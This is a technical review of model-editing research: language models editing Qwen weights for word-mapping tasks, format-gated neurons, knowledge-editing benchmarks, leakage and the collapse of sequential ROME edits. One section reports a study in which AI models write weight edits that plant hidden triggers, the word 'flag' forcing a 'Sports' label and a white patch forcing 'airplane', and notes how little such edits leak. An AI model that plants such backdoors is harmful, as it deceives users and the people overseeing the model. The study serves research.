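Skianis and Likas asked four language models to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it would perform six word-mapping tasks: giving antonyms, capitals, past tenses and French translations, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. For each task, the editing model received sixteen examples and the exact test format, with the word after "Input:" and the answer after "Output:". The unedited Qwen model scored 0% to 3% in this format.

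They compared the edits with putting the sixteen examples in the unchanged model's prompt and with training the model on the examples by gradient descent. The training changed either all the weights, a single matrix by a rank-one update, or small added matrices (a method called LoRA).

| Method | Familiar format | Question-answer format | Loss on other tasks | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
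| Examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.1% | 0 points | 17.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's edits | 88.5% | 13.4% | 6.3 points | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's edits | 90.4% | 31.1% | 5.8 points | 17.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon's edits | 93.0% | 16.0% | 12.9 points | 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra's edits | 92.6% | 12.8% | 7.3 points | 17.5 |
| Rank-one gradient update | 88.2% | 48.1% | 6.9 points | 17.5 |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 59.6% | 12.6 points | 18.5 |
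| Training all weights | 86.5% | 56.0% | 11.1 points | 17.5 |

In the familiar format, the edits matched both alternatives, and no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The table slightly overstates the editors' scores because it covers only finished runs. With every run counted, Opus falls to 80.5%. The editors could also supply antonyms themselves, and in about half of the runs they wrote extra word pairs into their code. When the rules forbade this, Gemini scored 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for gradient training.

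Gemini's edits were also accurate in other models, scoring about 97% on both Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. On harder tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, such as counting a word's letters, Gemini's finished edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA. Gemini scored higher largely because it wrote the rule itself into the weights.

Changing the labels to "Q:" and "A:" broke most of the edits. Fable's accuracy fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt stayed at 89%. Using a larger model did not reliably help. On three of the tasks, Fable's edits scored 59% under the new labels in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 2% in one with 7 billion.

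The gate is the cause. In most runs, the editor measured how the sixteen examples shifted the residual stream at the prompt's last token, then wrote that shift into the weights. The sparsest edits put it in a few neurons, with a gate fitted to the state at that token. In the 23 edits that relied on such neurons, their median activation was 6.1 on the intended task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text, so they responded mainly to the format.

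A prompt in a different format matches these neurons less closely, and their effect shrinks faster than the match does. A neuron that adds 12 points in the familiar format would add fewer than 2 at a 40% match, too little to close a 7-point gap.

A format detector probably also explains some of the losses on other tasks, since those tests used the same labels. Gemini's edits lowered scores by 13 points on average across sixteen runs. Two of those runs changed only 4,478 weights, and Skianis and Likas conclude that even a very small edit can interfere with other tasks. Perplexity barely reflected these losses and instead tracked the size of the edit. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised it by more than 5%, compared with five of the 14 that changed more than ten million.

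### What happens when the editor knows the wordings

The editors had good reason to fit one format, because they knew that the test would use only that one. Skianis and Likas therefore told Astra that the score would be the average over four formats, and listed them:

| | Told one format | Told four formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Input" and "Output" | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| "Q" and "A" | 12.8% | 84.7% |
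| An arrow after the word | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| "word" and "answer" | 19.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 32.3% | 77.9% |
| Weights changed (median) | 545,664 | 8,715,983 |
| Perplexity | 17.5 | 19.9 |

The broader edits lowered accuracy in the original format and changed sixteen times as many weights, and accuracy still depended on the format. On five further formats, which the researchers chose before seeing any results, the edits reached 20.9% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for examples in the prompt. Gradient training reached between 17% and 30%, so its advantage under the "Q" and "A" labels did not reflect a general robustness to wording.

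Removing the gate doesn't solve the problem either. Skianis and Likas wrote one script that built a gated neuron from the same shift and another that added the shift everywhere. With the "Q" and "A" labels, the ungated version scored 42% and the gated one 27%. With "word" and "answer", the ungated version scored 41% and the gated one 45%. The ungated version also raised perplexity from 17 to 47.

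Edits can fail on new words as well as new formats. In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemini the test words without their answers. Its edits scored 100% on those words, but on held-out words they scored only 7% for antonyms, 17% for capitals and 0% for translations, because Gemini had stored a separate answer for each word. Tasks that follow a rule scored much higher on held-out words, at 87% for past tenses and 100% for arithmetic. When Gemini saw only the sixteen training words, again without answers, its edits averaged 94% on unseen test words.

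An edit that makes "ladder" trigger "violin" should be less affected by changes of format if its gate depends on the word itself and not the sentence around it. ROME has a similar advantage because it takes its key from the subject's name, which most paraphrases of a fact keep. The gate can still be too narrow. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added memory, responded to almost no rephrased prompts in the tests in *ALOE* (2026).

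### When the model writes freely

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of supplying the correct tokens and cutting the answer off by making the test more realistic one step at a time. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
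| Prompt also contains a task instruction | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Supplying the correct tokens inflated ROME's score by about 8 points, and cutting the answer off inflated it by 23. Without the task instruction, letting the model generate its own tokens lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points, but letting the answer run on lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%.

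In typical failures, the edited model gave the right answer and then continued badly. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it ended on April 2nd. A program that reads only the first word after "ladder" can ignore whatever follows "violin", but someone who wants only a fixed reply also has to make the model stop there.

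The widely quoted 38.5% is an average across six methods on Llama 2 with very different scores, including 1.2% for GRACE and 58.5% for ROME. Rewording the questions mattered less than these changes to the test. On Llama 3 under realistic conditions, ROME scored 69.1% on the edited questions and 57.0% on paraphrases.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of editing methods. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), MEMIT came first on CounterFact under multiple-choice scoring, the standard for that dataset, and last under both alternatives. Some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), now makes free generation a core measure.

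There is little evidence about longer contexts. ROME lost 5.5 points from the task instruction alone. In the study by Skianis and Likas, putting one worked example before the question lowered the accuracy of every edited model by 5 to 18 points, although examples normally help. The gate had to recognise the state at the last token, and the extra text changed that state. Gemini avoided this problem when it was known in advance that the prompt would contain examples. With two antonym examples, its edited model scored 92.1% and the unedited model 68.9%. All of these additions are short, so they don't show whether an edit still works after many pages of text. At that length, an edit that relies on attention can also weaken because attention is spread over more tokens.

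### Does the model use the changed fact?

After an edit that changes someone's citizenship to Japanese, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is head of state of that person's country. Two benchmarks made such consequences a standard test. MQuAKE (2023) uses questions that chain several facts together, and RippleEdits (2024) tests facts that should change along with the edited one. Early editing methods did poorly on both.

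They still do. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with facts from MQuAKE, all in one batch. They asked for the answer alone and then for step-by-step reasoning first. AlphaEdit, in the table below, is a MEMIT-style method that confines its changes to directions the old keys barely use:

| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Multi-step question | Edited question, with reasoning | Multi-step question, with reasoning |
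| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 78.0% | 52.5% | 11.7% | 24.7% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 65.1% | 12.8% | 28.9% | 11.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 72.0% | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| Training on multi-step questions | 98.6% | 96.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% | 43.6% |

Reasoning made the model worse even at repeating the edited fact. The paper attributes this to reasoning exposing the conflict between an implausible new fact and what the model learned in training. In one case the trained model recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled this "fictional" and returned to its old answer. Including reasoning in the training answers raised the last figure in the table from 43.6% to 83.0%.

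Implausibility can't fully explain why the weight edits often failed, though. On a second dataset of realistic changes, such as new company heads, models edited with ROME recalled 5.3% of the edited facts after reasoning, and those edited with AlphaEdit recalled 17.5%. The edits may also fail because reasoning puts a lot of text before the answer, whereas ROME tests its value vector after prefixes of at most ten tokens.

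*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) explains the multi-step failures in more detail. To answer the question about the head of state in one go, the model has to represent "Japan" at the words "the country she is a citizen of", early enough for later layers to look up the next fact. Shi tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 213 such questions. After fine-tuning, the models stated the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly. When asked the same questions about their original facts, the unedited models were right 51% to 54% of the time.

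Fine-tuning had taught the models to say "Japan" without changing what they represented at the earlier phrase. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at that phrase was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of questions. On a shorter form of the questions, replacing that vector with the model's own vector for the new answer raised accuracy from below 30% to about 54%. This is good evidence that the second step still worked and only needed the right input.

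Shi then added a training term that pulls the vector at the phrase towards the one the unedited model produces for "This is about Japan". Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, counting an output as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. Under a stricter rule, the best result fell from 71% to 50%, still above the 15% for ordinary fine-tuning and the 35% for the unedited model's original knowledge.

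Weight edits fail for a different reason. An edit takes effect only when its key appears, which happens when the question names the edited subject. On the same 213 questions, which name the subject, AlphaEdit scored 46% to 53%, almost as high as the models scored using their original knowledge. But the question about the woman's country never mentions Japan, so it doesn't activate an edit to Japan's head of state. When only the second fact had changed, AlphaEdit answered 6% to 12% of questions correctly. Most questions in Shi's wider test ended in an edited fact, which explains why AlphaEdit's overall score was 10% to 19%, similar to its score in Qwen3-32B.

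Reasoning aloud could solve this problem by writing the missing name into the text. *EngramEdit* (2026) attaches new facts to short literal sequences of tokens. On 3,000 MQuAKE questions, reasoning aloud raised this method's accuracy and lowered that of three others, whether the questions took two, three or four steps. Writing out the name is therefore enough only if it reliably triggers the edit.

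Whether the forced output holds also depends on which layer is edited. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), accuracy on the first step of two-step questions was 28.3% after an edit to layer 5 and 3.3% after an edit to layer 20. Redundant edits helped with multi-step questions but made the model's ordinary answers less natural. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% gain over the best earlier method on MQuAKE, but the gain is hard to interpret because the score only measures whether the new answer is more probable than the old one.

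The gap is larger still when the output is a picture. Gao and colleagues tested text edits, such as turning apples blue, in models that also generate images. The best combination of model and method produced the new answer in text 76.3% of the time but showed it in only 18.5% of images. Making the model write out the relevant fact before drawing raised the image rate for every combination, by up to 18.6 percentage points.

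### Do weight edits transfer better than steering?

Two studies found that changes to weights carried over to new situations better than steering did. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer truthfully when instructed to lie. Their method, which needs no gradients, compares activations under instructions to lie and to tell the truth, then rescales the 4% of weights in each matrix that contribute most to the difference.

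For the test of transfer, they wrote general-knowledge questions in seven formats, built each intervention from 200 pairs of prompts in one format and tested it in the others. Across four models, the results were:

| Truthful answers | Unedited | Steering | Weight edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New single-turn formats, average | 65.3% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 33.4% | 63.5% | 97.0% |
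| Conversations of several turns, average | 52.1% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

Llama accounts for much of the weight edit's lead in single-turn formats, which falls from 12 points to about 5 when averaged over the other three models. In longer conversations the results were mixed, and on two of the four models the weight edit did worse than no edit. The edits also sometimes generalised too far, reducing compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction, by 8 to 29 points on four models.

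In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model towards a trait and another towards its opposite, subtracted one set of weight changes from the other and added the difference to the model. On tests of flattery that differed substantially from the training examples, this changed the content of answers more than activation steering did. They say their evidence is limited to simple tasks and mainly one steering method. In an informal replication posted in reply to their article, weight arithmetic beat five other steering methods and lost to eight, although it ran at a weaker setting.

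Neither study isolates the effect of storing a change in the weights. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues note that their edit acts on many layers, while the steering in their format test acts on one. Steering several layers still scored 4.2 and 5.3 points below the edit on their two main benchmarks, but they did not try this in the format test. They also tried different numbers of settings for the two methods. Fierro and Roger compared a direction found by training with one found by averaging activations, so the training itself may have produced the advantage.

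Both studies also concern broad tendencies, while a forced output needs one exact answer on a narrow trigger. In that case, a rank-one edit to a feed-forward layer adds a vector to the activations, just as steering does, so the two must transfer equally well to new wording if the vector, layer and strength at every token are the same. Any difference in practice must come from the choice of layers, the vector or the gate that sets its strength at each token.

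## Does one edit leak into unrelated behaviour?

A single edit usually leaves a model's answers about distant subjects almost unchanged, but it often changes what the model says when the trigger is somewhere in the prompt. The first leakage tests mostly used prompts without the trigger, so they underestimated the leakage.

### Similar subjects

In 2022 Meng and colleagues tested whether ROME edits changed a model's answers about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other Seattle landmarks after an edit to the Space Needle. GPT-J's score on these subjects fell by only about four points, so the edits appeared precise.

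Later models give similar results on this test. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* reports 1,683 separate edits to Llama 3 8B, with two further tests that keep the edited subject in the prompt. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the true answer was more probable than the edit's new one:

| Llama 3 8B | Similar subjects | Same subject, other relations | Edited fact stated before the question |
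| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 87.2% | 92.7% | 64.3% |
| ROME | 82.2% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| MEMIT | 82.5% | 17.4% | 30.6% |
| PMET | 81.1% | 19.8% | 32.1% |

Similar subjects lost only about five points with each method. An edit should damage a fact more when the fact's key overlaps more with the trigger's, as the leakage ratio predicts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) measured a comparable effect in a small research model that stores facts in an added memory. Among facts that shared part of the memory with the edited fact, an edit disturbed 5% of those whose internal vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.2 to the edited fact's, 21% of those between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50% of those between 0.4 and 0.6. Randomly chosen unrelated facts stayed stable.

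### The same subject in other relations

The largest drop in the table is on other questions about the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model tends to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, the inserted answer had an average probability of 48.4% on such prompts, compared with 3.3% for the correct answer.

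This is still a problem in newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, where Ye, Yang and colleagues found such errors in 67% of cases after a ROME edit. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how each of 1,000 sampled edits to Llama 3 8B affected one other fact about the same subject and one fact about an unrelated subject. Across four editing methods, the edits disrupted facts about the same subject more.

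ROME preserves the layer's outputs on random text, but this does little to protect other facts about the subject, because they share the subject's key. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small network to split the subject's vector into a part related to the edited fact and an unrelated part, then change only the related part.

Some benchmarks now test the two kinds of leakage separately. *UniEdit* (2025) has one test for the same subject with a different relation and another for the same relation with a different subject. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference when a method does well on one test and badly on the other.

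### The trigger mentioned in passing

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues were the first to show how much the original test had missed. They edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" became more likely.

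To measure this, they took the original questions about similar subjects and put the edited fact in front of each one. A question about Montesquieu's native language, for instance, became "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The results for GPT-J were:

| GPT-J | Original test | Edited fact stated first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
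| Fine-tuned, one layer | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also did worse on the stricter test, because the extra sentence contains a wrong answer. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, ROME scored 4 points lower on the original test and 30 points lower on the stricter one. Putting the edited fact first also raised the KL divergence from the unedited model about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT.

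Those figures are dated, but the stricter test still shows more leakage in Llama 3 8B. With the edited fact in the prompt, ROME scored 12 points below the unedited model and MEMIT 34 points below. The effect varies a lot between models. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, ROME scored 8.8% on this test, compared with 58.3% for the unedited model, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

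Much of this leakage comes from the extra attention an edited subject attracts. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* tested this explanation by restoring the unedited model's attention shares in ten consecutive layers of an edited GPT-J. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% and 90% on the two tests that mention the subject. Penalising the extra attention while searching for ROME's value vector helped less. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the score on other facts about the subject from 29.4% to 47.7%, still far below the unedited model's 92.7%. It also lowered success on paraphrases from 99.5% to 96.9%.

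An edit to the last feed-forward layer should avoid this particular problem, since no attention follows it.

### Unrelated text and general benchmarks

A single edit's effect on behaviour unrelated to the trigger is usually hard to detect. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edited OLMo-7B to stop it from reproducing memorised passages. They were suppressing outputs rather than forcing them, but they used a familiar kind of edit that changes what a few feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream. They edited the model for 634 passages, restoring the original weights after each one. With about five neuron updates per passage, scores on three general benchmarks moved by less than 0.4 points.

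The same edits also damaged 19.3% of the unedited model's correct predictions in other sentences where a suppressed token was the right next word. For example, an edit to stop the model predicting "violin" after one sentence could also damage its prediction of "violin" in other sentences where that word was correct. General benchmark scores barely changed because few of the questions depend on any particular word.

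### A forced label on news articles

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested a trigger in a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. GPT-6 Astra edited 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the model, to make it answer "Sports" when an article ended with the word "flag".

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
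| "Sports" on 1,710 triggered articles from other categories | 0.94% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 7,600 ordinary articles | 94.79% | 94.50% |
| False "Sports" on 3,990 untriggered articles | 0.70% | 0.95% |

The edit raised the number of falsely labelled articles from about 28 to about 38, so it leaked very little on this test. Training the model on mislabelled examples also gave a 100% hit rate, with 1.25% false "Sports" labels and an accuracy of 94.02%. But the edit didn't always do better than training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison from a different fine-tuned copy of the model, the edit produced 0.48% false labels and training produced 0.38%.

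The study provides little evidence about inputs close to the trigger. It did not separately test "flags", "flagship" or "banner", or an article that mentions a flag in the middle of a sentence. The trigger always came just before the part of the prompt where the model chooses a label, so an edit that depends on this position would have scored just as well. The test also compared only the probabilities of four labels, so it can't show whether the edited model would start writing about sport in free text. Nor does it show whether the result would hold in a larger model.

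### Leakage in the whole output distribution

A leak can make "violin" far more probable without making it the top answer, and a test that checks only the top answer won't detect the change. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch. The usual score on similar subjects fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the edited model's most probable next token matched the unedited model's on just 76.8% of the same prompts. When they varied how strongly MEMIT preserves old associations, over four orders of magnitude, the usual score changed by 2.6 points and the agreement between top tokens by 21 points. A later paper, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, also measures KL divergence and the overlap between the models' top tokens.

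KLOD, a method from Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, tries to limit these hidden changes while it makes the edit. It trains one feed-forward matrix by gradient descent, but with a different loss from ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary loss falls whenever the target becomes more probable, whether the edit raises the target's logit or lowers the others. It also keeps rewarding a higher probability long after the target is in first place. KLOD replaces it with three terms:

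$$L = \max\!\big(0,\ \text{logit}(0.85) - \text{logit}(p)\big) + 0.6\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q) + 1.2\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the target's probability, so the first term has no effect once $p$ reaches 85%. In the second term, $q_0$ and $q$ are the distributions before and after the edit, with the target removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The third term compares the full distributions $P_0$ and $P$ at the earlier positions in the prompt, where the edit should change nothing.

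The second term, $D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\|q)$, measures how much an edit changes the relative probabilities of the tokens other than the target. Suppose that after "ladder" the unedited model gives "to" 60%, "and" 30% and a full stop 10%, with almost nothing for "violin". One edit raises "violin" to 85% and leaves the others at 9%, 4.5% and 1.5%. Their proportions are still 6:3:1, so the divergence is zero. Another edit also raises "violin" to 85% but leaves "to" with 1.5%, "and" with 4.5% and the full stop with 9%. Its divergence is 0.90 because it reverses the order of the alternatives, which wasn't necessary to achieve the same hit rate.

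Jeong and colleagues tested KLOD after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, so their figures do not measure the leakage from one edit. On unrelated prompts, the KL divergence at the answer was 1.1 with KLOD and 10.1 with fine-tuning the same matrix with the ordinary loss. The edited model's top tokens matched the unedited model's 44.8% of the time with KLOD and 1.9% with fine-tuning. However, KLOD generalised less well to paraphrases, with a success rate of 47.4% compared with 55.8% for fine-tuning. Raising the 85% threshold to almost 100% increased KLOD's paraphrase success to 62.4% but reduced the top-token agreement to 19.5%.

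The second term helped most when the unedited model gave the target a very low probability, as with "violin" after "ladder". It improved agreement by 45.7 points in the quarter of edits with the least likely targets and by 33.3 points in the quarter with the most likely ones.

Jeong and colleagues also checked which words replaced the original top predictions. With only the first term of the loss, the top prediction changed on 98% of unrelated CounterFact prompts, but it changed to a word from the new answer in question on only 19% of prompts. On ZsRE, the corresponding figures were 49% and 0.1%. A test that only checks whether the new answer has overtaken the old one would therefore miss most of the damage. Some of the remaining changes could be to new answers from the other 2,999 edits, which the count does not separate, so the proportion may be different for a single edit.

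### Always-on and gated injection

Reviews of steering tend to describe it as precise. Ostermann and colleagues rate all three families of steering methods as good for specificity, meaning that studies commonly find little effect on unrelated abilities. Measurements from 2026 are less favourable when the steering vector acts at every position.

The first "be concise" vector that Hennara and colleagues describe nearly halved a model's maths score, and the ungated shift that Skianis and Likas tested nearly tripled perplexity. Hakimi and colleagues found that activation steering suppressed memorised passages about as well as their edits did, but made the model's text repetitive more often.

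The "violin" example shows why forcing an output with always-on injection does so much damage. A push of 8 points at every position raises the probability of "violin" to 23% wherever it was 0.01%. Every other token's probability falls by 23%, so perplexity on ordinary text rises by about 30%. If a gate lets through only 1.25% of the push, "violin" gains 0.1 points, its probability rises from 0.010% to 0.011%, and perplexity rises by about 0.001%.

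Few experiments test the same push with and without a gate. In the clearest one, also by Hennara and colleagues, a push towards the right document format improved the score only when it was limited to the first token of the answer.

A gate keeps an edit from affecting ordinary text much better than it keeps it from affecting text that resembles the trigger. In the study by Skianis and Likas, for example, the word-mapping neurons stayed inactive on ordinary text but activated on other tasks in the same format.

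### Do fewer changed weights mean less leakage?

Papers often present a small number of changed weights as a sign of precision. The mathematics gives little support for this. For a rank-one edit $uv^\top$, the average squared change in the layer's output on ordinary text is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert uv^\top h\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2\; v^\top C\,v, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top].$$

The result depends on the length of $u$ and on how strongly $v$ responds to ordinary text, but not on the number of nonzero entries.

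An edit that changes fewer weights can leak more into unrelated text. Each feed-forward matrix of this kind in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 columns of 1,600 weights. If a neuron had the same activation at every token, changing its column alone would act as an always-on injection, which could add 8 points to "violin" everywhere. A ROME edit changes all ten million weights of the matrix, but with a typical leakage ratio of 1.25% it adds only about 0.1 points on ordinary text, 1/80 as much.

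Experiments point the same way. Wang and colleagues also forced the label "airplane" on an image classifier when a small white patch appeared in the corner of the picture. Four language models wrote edits with a 100% hit rate:

| Editor | Weights changed | Accuracy on ordinary images | False "airplane" labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 91.96% | 1.11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83,407 | 90.53% | 1.76% |
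| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29,769 | 69.47% | 24.41% |

DeepSeek's edit did the most damage of the four, although it changed the fewest weights. The edits by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-V3 left accuracy at 83.5% and 85.8%. This network is not a transformer, but the same reasoning applies to any layer that multiplies activations by weights.

Hakimi and colleagues compared their method with REVS, an earlier one, on a transformer. Their method used about five neuron updates per passage and damaged 19.3% of the other sentences that needed the same tokens. REVS used 376 updates and damaged 4.1%. Part of the gap is because their edits were stronger, leaving only 24% of the passages recoverable, compared with 32% for REVS. The number of updates is also a poor measure of edit size, since five large updates can change the model more than hundreds of small ones.

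The larger word-mapping edits tended to raise perplexity more, so an edit's size is somewhat useful as a warning, but even very small edits interfered with other tasks.

### Precise edits or narrow tests?

Small edits may score well because they leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, or because the tests sample few of the inputs on which they could fail.

The first reading has good support for text far from the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary news articles and OLMo's benchmark scores hardly changed. KL divergence and agreement between top tokens would be stricter checks, but the large recent measurements of both come from models with thousands of edits.

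The second reading fits better for inputs closer to the trigger. Each time researchers chose inputs because an edit might plausibly affect them, they found much more leakage. These inputs included other facts about the same subject, prompts that stated the edited fact and sentences that needed the same token.

Tests on random prompts often miss such failures. Suppose the "ladder" edit also fires on "stepladder", and one prompt in 1,000 contains that word. A test with 200 random prompts has an 82% chance of including no prompt with that word. A test with 4,000 would include about four, but failing all four would lower the model's score by only 0.1 percentage points. Twenty sentences written to contain "stepladder" would expose the fault.

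## What happens when edits accumulate, and why can one edit ruin a model?

A single ROME edit can destroy a model because of an error in the method's original code, which researchers found and fixed in 2024. A long series of edits also does damage, because each new edit disturbs the earlier ones. Solving for all the edits together avoids most of this damage.

### How one edit ruins a model

Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The model's perplexity rose fifty-fold, and the change to its weights was about a thousand times larger than normal. A similar edit about Sri Lanka, a name of more than one token, did no harm with the name at the start of the prompt. Neither did an edit that made Paris the capital of Germany, with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt.

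The harmful edits almost all have a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently traced the fault to ROME's code. The published formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. In two places the code instead used $k_o$, the subject's key with no random text before it:

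$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_o}.$$

For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the mistake does little harm. They differ when the subject is the first token of a text, because that token has no earlier tokens to attend to and its activations are quite unlike those of later tokens. The two keys then barely overlap after the rescaling by $C^{-1}$, and the denominator is close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues measured an average denominator of 0.04 for harmful edits and 9.60 for normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to 26,085.

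The two-neuron layer from the ROME example shows the effect. In that example, $C^{-1}k_*$ was $(0.25, 1)$ and the denominator was 1.25. If the first-token key is $(4, -0.95)$, the denominator falls to 0.05. The edit still adds the intended 8 points to "violin" when the trigger is at the start of the text. But when the trigger appears later, with its usual key $(1,1)$, the edit adds 200 points, and it adds 160 points for an unrelated input with the key $(0,1)$.

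The repair is to use the same averaged key everywhere. With it, the highest perplexity after any of the formerly harmful edits to GPT-2 XL was 70.7. But the first token's key differs from the averaged key, so the edit often fails on that token. For subjects that used to cause collapse, the repaired method succeeded on only 5% of edited prompts in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. Putting random text before the test prompts raised both figures to 100%, but success on paraphrases remained at 17% and 33%.

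Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. In a model without a start marker, the risky case is a prompt that begins with the trigger "Ladder", so it is safer to put some text before the trigger, both when making the edit and when using it.

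Gupta and colleagues also applied 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. On the CounterFact scores below, random choice would give 50%:

| Version of ROME | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Averaged key throughout | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| Key without random text throughout | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

Both repairs prevented the sudden collapse but not gradual damage. With the averaged key, the score on similar subjects was 80.6% when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, and 59.5% after 5,000 edits to the same copy.

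### How later edits undo earlier ones

ROME's typical leakage of 1.25% adds up over many edits. If the leaks from different edits point in unrelated directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 6,400 edits disturb the input about as much as one full edit would. If every leak points the same way, 80 edits do the same.

Edits with overlapping keys interfere much sooner. Suppose the two-neuron layer already has the edit that adds 8 points to "violin" after "ladder", whose key is $(1,1)$. A second ROME edit should add 8 points to "teapot" after "lantern", whose key is $(0,1)$. The first edit leaked 6.4 points of "violin" onto "lantern", so the second edit also has to cancel those. Its strength works out as the activation of the second neuron, which is 1 for both words. "Ladder" therefore receives the whole correction as well:

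| | After the first edit | After the second edit | Both solved together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "violin" after "ladder" | 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| "teapot" after "ladder" | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "violin" after "lantern" | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "teapot" after "lantern" | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The second edit has replaced the first. The layer could have held both, since solving for them together gives the gates $(1,0)$ for "violin" and $(-1,1)$ for "teapot", which keep the two words apart. Because the keys are so similar, gates that separate them respond more strongly to ordinary text than the separately solved gates did.

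The norm, or overall size, of the edited matrices also grows as edits accumulate. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) measured this growth in Llama 3 8B over up to 10,000 edits. The norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to twice its original value with AlphaEdit, while the norms of the unedited layers stayed the same. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same pattern with four editing methods in GPT-2 XL, and also found that scores on general tasks fell.

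The growth can compound because a larger matrix produces larger outputs, so the next edit has more to correct and makes a larger change. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth for a simplified version of ROME with $C$ set to the identity, and its measurements fit that prediction.

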